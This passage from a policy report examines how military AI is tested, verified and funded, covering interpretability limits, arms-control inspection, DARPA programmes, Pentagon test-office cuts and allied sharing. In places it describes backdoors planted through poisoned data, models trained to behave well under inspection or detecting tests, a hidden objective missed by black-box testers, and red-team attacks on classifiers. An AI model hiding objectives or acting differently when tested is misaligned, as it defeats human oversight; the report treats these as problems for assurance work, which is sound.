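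These methods are still slow and labour-intensive. Anthropic's researchers took hours to explain a single short prompt. At three hours each, explaining the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take one person about four and a half working years. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university researchers, says that academic work has laid the foundations for causal methods but that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". Automating the explanations could reduce the labour, but at the risk of producing fluent accounts that are untrue.

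Agents are more work to test because the tester has to explain a sequence of actions. The cause of a failure may be something the agent read or stored in its memory 40 steps earlier, and its internal state when it fails may not reveal that cause. For such cases, DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records and trace a failure from the agent's behaviour, without access to the model's internals.

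Repairing a fault is also harder than finding it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo, notes that researchers can edit a model to change one fact or remove dangerous knowledge, but that such edits often damage its performance elsewhere. According to the memo, AI companies expected to need five to ten years to reliably understand how their models work internally. The memo argues for more funding but advises against relying on interpretability alone.

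For now, interpretability methods are better at finding particular faults than at showing that a model has none. A tester can establish that a classifier depends on snow, for example, but finding nothing suspicious may mean that the tester looked at the wrong features.

### What a foreign inspector can measure

Arms control inspectors have usually been able to measure something physical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the two missiles externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* mentions an identical first stage.

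American inspectors could tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 without opening it, by holding a neutron detector near it. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, which pass through a missile's casing, and three warheads produce a different pattern of readings from one. The Soviet Union couldn't easily fake the reading, and both sides' physicists agreed on what it meant.

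A model's weights are a list of perhaps 70 billion numbers, and no agreed measurement of them shows whether the model will escalate a crisis or ignore an order to stop. The same weights can be used to sort a hospital's records or a target list, depending on the instructions and tools that accompany them. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file and later confirm that it had not changed. But the fingerprint would not show what the model does, and the owner could keep another model on another computer.

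Interpretability could in principle supply the missing measurement. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, judge that it is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Rival governments would be harder to convince than experts. The inspected state would also have built the model, so it could have trained the model to behave well under conditions resembling an inspection.

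Their paper, which Help Net Security reported on in June 2026, calls on AI researchers to help build the tools that arms control lacks. States would first define the capabilities they want to prohibit and agree which components an inspector may examine, such as weights, code, training data and logs. Several parties would do the checking, instead of each state vouching for itself. Until states agree on definitions, people would have to stay in charge of the systems.

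Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so this is closer to a neutron reading than anything in the weights. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and they want research to test this. They may be wrong, because the classifier that picks a drone's targets can be small, while a very large model may only plan deliveries of spare parts. A government could also train a military model in a civilian data centre. Monitoring computing power might support a limit on the largest models, but it would not show whether any of them was safe.

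They also suggest that each state should insist that its rivals keep people in control of their weapons, reasoning that even an enemy's officers may be less dangerous than an enemy's fully autonomous system. Inspectors could check part of this without examining the model, for instance by watching a crew carry out a launch drill, but they could not check whether the crew would question the software's advice in a war. The experiments on operators suggest that human control may fail at that point.

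### Access enough to verify is access enough to copy

An inspector who could examine a rival's weights would learn much more than one who could only ask the model questions, as the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment found. Random questions are unlikely to expose a rare fault, but an inspector with the weights can search directly for inputs that make the model fail.

The search that finds a dangerous weakness in a target classifier would also show an enemy which paint pattern hides a truck from it. The weights may also contain secrets from the training data, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, attacks that extract memorised text are practical and realistic. Weights are also easier for an inspector to take than an SS-25 missile, because a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

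Fujimoto and Benz treat this as a common objection to arms control in general and cite a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An agreement is possible only when some inspection reveals enough to catch cheating without giving the other side information it could use to attack. The neutron detector met this condition because it could distinguish the missiles without showing how to build or defeat them.

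Even nuclear inspections can be difficult, because a detailed measurement of a warhead can reveal its design. Physicists have worked on measurements that would confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) continues that work.

An equivalent for AI might be a sealed computer on the owner's premises. The owner would load the model, the inspector would load a set of tests, and the machine would release only the number of failures. This would keep the weights from the inspector and the tests from the owner, who therefore could not train the model to pass them.

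Both sides would have to trust the computer, and neither would accept one the other had built. Fujimoto and Benz describe creating a computing system that every participating state trusts as an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. The inspector would also need proof, at the start and after every update, that the model on the computer was the one in the weapons. Even then, the model might detect that it was being tested.

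## What do governments pay for now?

Interpretability is years from giving foreign inspectors the evidence they need, and most of the other methods described so far are also unfinished. The United States seems to fund most of the publicly visible military safety research, largely through DARPA. These projects are small compared with the country's planned purchases of drones and computers. Governments seldom report spending on safety engineering separately, so any estimate depends on what one counts.

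### National research programmes

The table lists the main public programmes and a few civilian ones whose results a military could use. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Budget | Main property | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | From 2017 | — | Reliability | Papers and some software |
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | — | Interpretability | Papers and software |
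| GARD | DARPA | From 2019 | — | Reliability under attack | Papers, data and test software |
| AIQ | DARPA | From 2024 | — | Reliability | Papers |
| SABER | DARPA | From 2025 | — | Reliability under attack | Unclear |
| CLARA | DARPA | From 2026 | — | Reliability, interpretability | Too early to tell |
| AI Forge | DARPA, with two civilian agencies | From 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Interpretability, control, reliability under attack | Planned, preferably as open source |
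| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | From 2025 | £15 million at launch | Corrigibility | Planned |
| FaRADAI | European Defence Fund | From 2022 | — | Reliability | Some papers |
| Plan for explainable and general AI | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Early 2020s | — | Interpretability | Papers |

Assured Autonomy looked for ways to keep checking a system that learns after it has entered service. In one of its test problems, a neural network used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. GARD studied defences against inputs designed to fool a model, and AIQ looks for mathematical ways to predict when a model will work.

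SABER is closer to the battlefield. DARPA solicited tools that let a "red team", testers acting as the enemy, attack AI-enabled ground and air systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract with the arms maker BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. Later that month, the agency launched CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning, software that works by logical proof (Daigle, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, 2026). The hope is that people can check the proofs even where they can't check the neural network.

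The programmes differ in how much another country could learn from them. GARD's researchers published much of their test software, so any government can use it. SABER's findings will be harder to share, because a list of ways to fool an American drone would help an enemy as much as it would help the drone's designers.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the programme closest to the proposal to fund safety engineering. It began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (reliability under deliberate attack). DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI models.

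In January 2026 the sponsors held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting guide sets out 15 research problems, five in each area, and DARPA plans to update it every six months.

The interpretability problems include finding the causes of a model's behaviour and producing explanations automatically. The control area covers ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to let people correct them. The first robustness problem is manipulated training data. A very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor, and DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that data collected from the internet is clean, so it wants methods that limit how much bad data can influence a model. It also wants defences against AI attackers that send thousands of probes a second, and ways for a group of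 agents to keep working after an enemy has taken over one of them.

Some of this work goes beyond making existing practice safer. DARPA wants to secure systems that keep learning in the field, and holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. If the research succeeds, militaries may stop freezing their models between updates, and test results would go out of date sooner. Another of the 15 problems is how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries, and much of that work has little to do with weapons.

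DARPA says it funds work on these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies underfund them. NSF also wants to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The sponsors therefore expect safer AI to be used more, as the risk compensation argument predicts, but they see this as a benefit.

DARPA set out the terms in *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to American universities on 1 June. University teams would run projects lasting up to a year, and DARPA expects to make several awards annually. The companies would give the teams access to large models and computing power. Members would share the intellectual property, preferably under an open-source licence that lets anyone use the results. But DARPA expects to limit the key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents. A foreign government might therefore be able to download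 a finished tool, but it could not send its own specialist to help lead the work and bring home the know-how that isn't written down.

A year is long enough to build and try a new test method, but probably not to find out whether it predicts failures in service. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran for four years and still did not settle how much explanations help operators. The request was also for planning only and came with no money. NSF expected a nonprofit to launch a forum in summer 2026 to fund and manage the projects.

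### The offices that test weapons

New methods do little good unless someone applies them to weapons before soldiers use them. The US armed services carry out operational tests under the oversight of the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which also issued the 2024 manual on testing AI.

Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office sharply the following year. In his memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he called some of its functions redundant and an obstacle to fielding the best systems quickly. According to Military Times (2025), the memo would cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

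GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts, which differs slightly from the number of people employed.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
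| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts, mostly in space and cyber, but still has about half as many as before. It has also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees by 35%, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post has risen from about three to nearly four. These are rough averages, since some posts are administrative.

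Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster procurement route. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports Hegseth's estimate that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The salaries of the 48 staff to be cut could account for only a small part of that, and most of it presumably came from contracts for analysis. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget would fall by 80%.

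Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Unlike the services, which want the weapons they test, the test office has no stake in buying them, though Hegseth may be right that some of its work duplicated theirs. AI needs retesting after every important change, so the workload is likely to grow.

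Hegseth's claimed savings would pay for 100 AI Forge projects a year at $3 million each. Together, the two decisions would increase US research on how to test AI but leave fewer independent people to check that testers use it.

### What Congress has required

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. Separate appropriations provide the money, so a new duty does not always come with the staff to carry it out.

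LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. Section 1533, the most relevant to safety, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The deadline for assessing major systems is 2028, and the team ends in 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon announced its agent network in June 2026, so commanders could use such agents for well over a year before the team assesses them.

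Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the Pentagon can train and try out AI. These could be useful for safety tests, though the section doesn't reserve them for that. Section 1535 sets up a committee on the future of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the committee has until 31 January 2027 to report to Congress. Its work includes studying the risks of AI and planning for its adoption.

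Much of the rest of the act concerns security, which only partly overlaps with safety. Under section 1513, the Pentagon must write standards for protecting AI systems, and Lawfare notes that these standards will become requirements in procurement contracts. Another section requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. These measures would help stop an enemy from tampering with a target classifier, but they would not show whether the classifier fails in dust.

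For 2027, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This could be one of the cheapest useful measures in either the House or the Senate bill, because nobody outside the armed forces, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows how often military AI goes wrong. The subcommittee's text also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of disputes about the war with Iran and the firing of military leaders.

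### Britain, Europe and China

Britain divides the work between its defence ministry and a civilian body. The Ministry of Defence has had a directive on dependable AI since 2024. The teams that build each system presumably pay for much of the testing from their own budgets, which would make the spending hard to see. The civilian body, the AI Security Institute in the science ministry, studies dangerous capabilities and safeguards in the most advanced models. The government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million to start in 2023. The institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from several countries and companies, began with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

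Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million, or about $20 million, is 0.3% of that. This share overstates Britain's defence effort on safety, because the project's research is civilian and Britain does not pay for all of it.

The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, most of it for other kinds of technology. Its FaRADAI project aims to make military AI work reliably with little training data. The fund also influences safety by refusing to fund lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over the choice of targets. Such a rule costs almost nothing, but a country can still develop these weapons with its own money.

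NATO spends little of its own money on this research, and national governments cover most of the cost. Its science organisation brings together specialists whose governments pay for their work, and a NATO board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

Chinese spending is harder to trace. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds civilian research on explainable AI and publishes calls for proposals. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The records leave out secret contracts and don't show how much of the money went to testing. The military probably does pay for some testing, since armies usually want to know whether the equipment they buy works.

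### Safety money compared with total spending

The United States publishes enough for a rough comparison. The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) requests $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). This is part of a $350 billion request on top of the ordinary defence budget, and Congress may refuse some or all of it.

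| Request for 2027 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | 53.6 |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", mostly secret | 2.4 |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

None of these lines funds safety or assurance. If AI Forge makes ten awards a year at $3 million each, a generous reading of "several", it would cost $30 million a year, or 0.03% of the $102.5 billion request. The Pentagon describes the drone money as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with one year of research may be unfair. If the military spreads the money over five years, AI Forge's share rises to 0.15%.

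The budget also funds safety work outside AI Forge but does not list it separately. The drone money includes $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", which covers control software, interfaces and tests against real systems. Another $4.3 billion pays for people and exercises, including the training of drone operators. The Patriot shootings showed how much such training matters. If a tenth of these two items counted as safety engineering, that would be $880 million, nearly 30 times the assumed cost of AI Forge but still less than 1% of the request.

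That tenth is a guess that cannot be checked against any budget document. A flight test that shows whether a drone hits its target also shows whether it hits anything else, so accountants cannot easily separate the cost of safety from the cost of performance. The total is also too broad, because it includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Some of the new computers will probably run safety simulations, and the ordinary defence budget contains further spending on both AI and testing.

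The growth in spending may matter more than the exact share. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She added that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate".

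That would be an increase of about 240 times. Use might not grow as much as spending, since some of the money would go to logistics and factories. But if the United States flew only 20 times as many autonomous missions, it would have twice as many accidents as before, even with a safety method that cut accidents per mission by 90%.

In September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the House had proposed authorising $1.7 billion more for selected weapons than the Pentagon requested. That increase is more than 50 times AI Forge's annual cost of $30 million.

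### Why companies and charities leave a gap

A company has little reason to pay for knowledge that its competitors can use for free. Suppose a new test method would cost $10 million to develop and save each of eight AI companies $2 million. Together the companies would save $16 million, so the method is worth developing, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could each contribute $1.25 million, but a company that refused would save the full $2 million if the others went ahead. A government can pay for the method and publish it, which is roughly what AI Forge is meant to do.

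The gap varies by kind of failure. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) accepts that companies fix faults that cost them money, such as cars that crash and chatbots that serve customers badly. He expects them to neglect basic research on unexpected behaviour, protection against attacks by foreign states, and failures that arise when many agents interact and nobody is clearly liable. He suggests agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security.

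Critics of public funding can take his concession further than he does. AI companies also sell to banks and hospitals, which want systems that follow instructions, resist manipulation and keep a record of what they did. Anthropic carried out and paid for much of the best interpretability research described earlier. An arms maker whose drones crash in trials can lose its next contract. DARPA claims that these problems are underfunded, but it has an interest in saying so because it wants to fund them. Some public money will probably pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

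Customers can demand only the reliability they can check. A bank soon hears about a wrong payment, but an army may never learn that its drone hit the wrong building, and if it does, it may keep the error secret from the company that could fix it. Few commercial customers need a classifier that still works when an enemy paints trucks to deceive it. Public money for military AI therefore seems best spent on addressing rare failures and deliberate attacks, and on tests that require secret data.

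Charities could pay for research without expecting a profit, and some have large budgets. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research on AI in general, more than AI Forge would spend in a year on ten $3 million projects. But some donors do not want to improve weapons, and researchers without security clearances can't test classified systems. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 for policy research on military AI, which doesn't require improving weapons or holding a clearance.

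A government can also make its suppliers do the work. If a contract requires evidence that a drone strays on fewer than one flight in 1,000, the maker must fly it about 3,000 times without a failure, or find a cheaper way to prove the same thing. The maker will add the cost to the price, so taxpayers still pay. But it then has a reason to develop better test methods, and to keep them from its competitors.

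## How do allies share safety methods, and what stops them?

Allies have signed many statements of principle about military AI but share few of the tools for testing it. Endorsing a principle is easy and reveals nothing about anyone's weapons, whereas sharing a good test suite may mean handing over secret images, a company's software and a list of ways to fool a drone.

Stanley-Lockman's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021) sorts military cooperation on AI into five kinds: policy alignment, joint research, testing, staff exchanges, and the sharing of data and standards. She found that testing was important but underused. Some of the Pentagon arrangements she surveyed have changed since 2021, but her categories help to show what allies can share through each kind of cooperation.

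| Channel | What it mainly moves |
|---|---|
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Principles |
| REAIM summits | Principles |
| NATO's AI review board and standards | Principles, documents |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Principles |
| Network of government testing institutes | Documents, some tools |
| Test and evaluation agreements | Tools, data, people |
| AUKUS trials | Tools, data, people |
| Britain's agreement with Ukraine | Access to data |
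| Britain's partnership with the United States | Too new to tell |

### Declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration under which states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and train the people who use it. The endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups, including one on assurance. Officials can compare their testing practices in that group, but the declaration does not oblige anyone to share tests.

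The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced similar texts. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the 20 principles on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The United States had endorsed the text from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but neither it nor China signed this one. Several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

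More states joined later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are absent. Poland and the three Baltic states are also absent, although Finland and Norway, which border Russia too, endorsed the text. ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) lists Costa Rica among the first signatories, but the ministry's list does not include it.

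The A Coruña text promotes "responsibility by design", which means considering safety from a system's first plans to its retirement. It also encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security". That condition would let a government withhold almost any test result.

A state's decision to endorse a declaration is a poor predictor of whether it will share its safety methods. The United States refused to sign in February but announced a military AI partnership with Britain in September. Few governments would send their drones' test results to all 45 states on the Spanish list of endorsers.

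### Boards, standards and institutes

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and governability. The following year it created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members apply them, partly through the certification standard mentioned earlier. The board produces documents but does not test weapons, and a member that ignores its advice can still field a system.

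NATO also writes standardisation agreements, which set out, for example, how members format images and link their computers. Stanley-Lockman suggests using such agreements for military questions that civilian standards do not cover, such as how robust a system must be for a given operation. One of her examples is a requirement to record the lighting in the training images. An ally could then learn that a classifier had been trained only on daylight images, without learning how often it fails at night. But she warns that members find it easier to agree on standards than to apply them at home.

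The AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon's AI centre founded in 2020, had 16 members by 2021, including non-NATO countries such as Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore. Members focused on responsible AI at the first two meetings and added the workforce as a topic at the third. Stanley-Lockman thought it too early to say whether the partnership would lead to joint research or testing.

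Civilian institutes come closer to sharing methods. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test commercial models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let them test models before release. Microsoft and the American centre also plan to develop shared testing datasets and procedures. Microsoft intends to share its methods with other countries' institutes through the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

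This work matters to armed forces because their new AI agents often rely on commercial models. A method for testing whether a model ignores a stop command could be useful in a military headquarters as well as in a bank. But the institutes do not test missiles or drones, and their results for a chatbot do not show how a target classifier will perform in dust.

### Trials, test ranges and battlefield data

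Test and evaluation agreements are the oldest channel for sharing safety methods and may be the most useful. In 2021 the United States had such agreements with 11 allies, and a joint one with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These agreements let a country pay to use another's test range, post staff there and exchange test data. The participants can also form working groups on new methods.

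Testing AI on a foreign range has the extra advantage of showing how a system handles distribution shift, because the conditions are unfamiliar. Trials in a Norwegian winter may help a vehicle that passed its tests in Arizona learn to operate in the cold, or at least show that it can't. Stanley-Lockman adds that allies have more reason to trust a system that behaves predictably abroad than one tested only in the United States.

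The main gap was in Asia, where Japan, South Korea and India had no such agreement in 2021. They would have needed new arrangements to pay for tests or exchange the results.

Allies share know-how as well as equipment in joint exercises. In 2018 Australia hosted a trial of software that let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had each contributed parts of the software, and more than 100 engineers worked on and tested it. People who spend weeks repairing the same program learn about weaknesses that they would not put in a report.

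AUKUS has continued this kind of work. In a 2023 trial in Britain, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying. Later that year, testers in Australia attacked the navigation and communications of robotic vehicles to see whether the vehicles could still complete their missions. In another trial, according to Eurasia Review, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used algorithms that the partners had developed together. In September 2026, Britain and the United States fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) describes the firing as a first for either country and a gain in capability, but does not discuss how the crew ashore would stop the submarine if something went wrong.

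Britain's agreement with Ukraine, signed on 24 August 2026, gives British companies access to Ukrainian battlefield data. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million labelled battlefield images. To protect its troops, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the images. In return, according to Cole and Wilkinson, Britain will support Ukraine with its AI industry and research.

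The same images could improve safety, since they show real smoke, damage and camouflage that would be hard to reproduce on a British test range. But the Ministry of Defence, which has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for them, most wants technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. Such technology makes a drone more dependable for its owner, but also more likely to keep operating when nobody can recall it.

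The partnership with the United States is at an earlier stage. On 22 September the Prime Minister's Office announced that a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office were starting work on it. They aim to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. Making capabilities "trusted" could include joint testing, but the announcement doesn't specify any test method or safeguard that either side will share.

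### Export controls

American law can treat advice as an export. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons, technical data about them, and "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design, test or use a weapon. An American engineer who teaches a Norwegian team to test the target classifier in its drone is probably providing a defense service, even if she shares no files. Her employer would normally need the State Department's approval first. Other technology with both civilian and military uses comes under separate, usually looser rules.

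The regulations exempt published information, including what anyone can read in a library or hear at an open conference. They also exempt fundamental research at American universities, provided the researchers are free to publish the results. A university can lose this exemption if it lets a sponsor restrict publication. Open-source tools from a programme such as AI Forge should therefore be free to cross borders, as long as the funding terms do not limit who may see them.

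However, this exemption covers only the information itself. A company may need approval to provide a defence service even when everything its engineer says is already public. The rules are therefore strictest for hands-on help, where tacit knowledge matters most. For example, a Norwegian tester can download an American test program immediately, but may have to wait for a licence before its author can show him how to use it on a missile.

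AUKUS members have a broader exemption. Since September 2024, approved companies, universities and government bodies in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to exchange most defence equipment, data and services without individual licences. Britain and Australia relaxed their own controls at the same time. The exemption excludes especially sensitive technologies, and people handling classified material must still follow the security rules. An engineer could therefore teach a lesson in Bristol under the exemption but would need separate permission to teach it in Oslo or Tokyo.

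Governments have other ways to reduce the delay. An American agency can sometimes make a transfer itself under a cooperation agreement, so the company doesn't need a licence. Companies can also apply for one approval that covers several years of joint tests, though this works better for a planned programme than for an ally that has just discovered a dangerous fault.

Extending the AUKUS exemption to every ally would be simpler, but each new member adds people who could leak or misuse what they learn. A more cautious option is a general licence for particular services, such as teaching a published test method. Such a licence would be hard to draft, because it would have to allow training in how to find a classifier's faults without also allowing training in how to design a better weapon.

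### Secret test results

Militaries classify test results because an enemy could exploit a list of failures. Stanley-Lockman notes that allies may hesitate to share test data for this reason. A partial disclosure can be dangerous too. For example, the classifier discussed earlier erred on about one in 3,300 test images, but on one in 50 when there was dust.

If the owner shares only the drone's average error rate, an ally may send the drone to a desert and see more than 60 times as many errors as it expected whenever there is dust. The ally could then reasonably complain. But the owner would also have a reasonable complaint if it shared the error rate for dust and the ally leaked it, because the enemy would know when to move its trucks.

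Allies could exchange a system's limits instead of its failure rates. A warning such as "Do not rely on this classifier in dust" protects the ally's troops and reveals less than a table of errors by weather and vehicle type. An enemy could still learn something from it, so the two governments need to agree in advance who may read it. Stanley-Lockman likewise advises allies to decide beforehand which parts of testing they are most willing to exchange data on.

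Allies could also share a test and let each country keep its own results. Eurasia Review proposes this for checking how one model behaves on different allies' hardware, and argues that it would not require classified mission data. The country sharing the test would give up little, but the recipient would have to find every fault again for itself, which would waste time and possibly lives if both countries use the same classifier.

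Ukraine's arrangement with Britain is a compromise that lets the companies use the images but not take them away. An ally could offer test data in the same way, by letting a visiting team bring its model into the secure system, run the test and leave with a score. But the visitors would have to trust the host with their model, and the host would learn how well it worked.

Technical methods might reduce the need for such trust. In federated learning, each ally trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Engineers can create synthetic images that resemble the secret ones. Stanley-Lockman considered these techniques immature and expensive in 2021, and cited an estimate that federated learning needs ten times as much computing as ordinary training. Like any simulation, synthetic images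 may also leave out whatever causes the failure.

### When a company owns the model

A government cannot always share technical data about the systems it has bought. Stanley-Lockman points out that most American defence contracts give the rights to this data to the contractor. Two defence ministries may agree to exchange data about a drone and find that its maker can refuse. Their agreements usually commit them only to seek the company's consent on fair terms.

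Companies have commercial reasons not to share safety methods with an ally, since it may also buy from a competitor. They may also think that describing a safeguard makes it easier to defeat. Governments impose some of the secrecy too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. An ally that isn't told about such measures is unlikely to benefit from them.

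Civilian institutes have the same problem when testing is voluntary. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. If the reports are right, even a well-funded institute in a closely allied country can lose access to a model when the company declines to share it.

A defence ministry can best solve this before signing the contract, by requiring the right to test each version, to pass the results to named allies, and to be told of any change to a safeguard. The company will probably charge more for these rights, but it will charge even more once the armed forces depend on its product. Several allies buying the same model could insist on the same terms, which would give a small country some of a large one's bargaining power.

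A company can also let testers send inputs to its model and record the answers without disclosing how the model works. This suits many reliability tests, but in Anthropic's experiment with a model that had a hidden objective, the team that could only question the model failed to find the objective. To find a rare or deliberate fault, testers may need deeper access, perhaps on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

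### Different standards and legal duties

Allies can run the same test and report different failure rates because they define failure differently. Suppose a classifier mislabels 12 vehicles in 3,000 trials, and its operator notices nine of the mistakes in time. A country that counts every wrong label would report a failure rate of one in 250, while one that counts only the mistakes the operator doesn't notice in time would report one in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but neither country should copy the other's into its own assurance case.

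Allies also have different legal duties. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Britain and most other NATO members belong to the protocol. The United States doesn't, though it reviews its weapons under its own rules. British lawyers can draw on an American review, but they have to reach their own conclusion and may need evidence that the Americans did not collect. Stanley-Lockman warns that allies whose systems are based on different legal assumptions could field equipment that their partners cannot use.

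Allies can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on what to record and letting each government judge the results against its own threshold for acceptable risk. In the example above, testers would report all 12 wrong labels and mark the nine that the operator caught. Either country could then calculate its own rate.

Shared records also save a lot of testing. If five allies each run 3,000 trials of the same classifier, they run 15,000 in total. If they share 3,000 and each adds 300 in its own climate and with its own crews, they need only 4,500. The saving depends on the shared trials being relevant to everyone. It would be much smaller if one ally planned to use the classifier at sea and the others on land.

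NATO makes decisions by consensus among 32 members, so agreeing on a common form could take years. A few countries that use the same drone can start sooner, and others can adopt their form if it proves useful. But if several small groups do this separately, each could produce a different form.

### Recipients without testers

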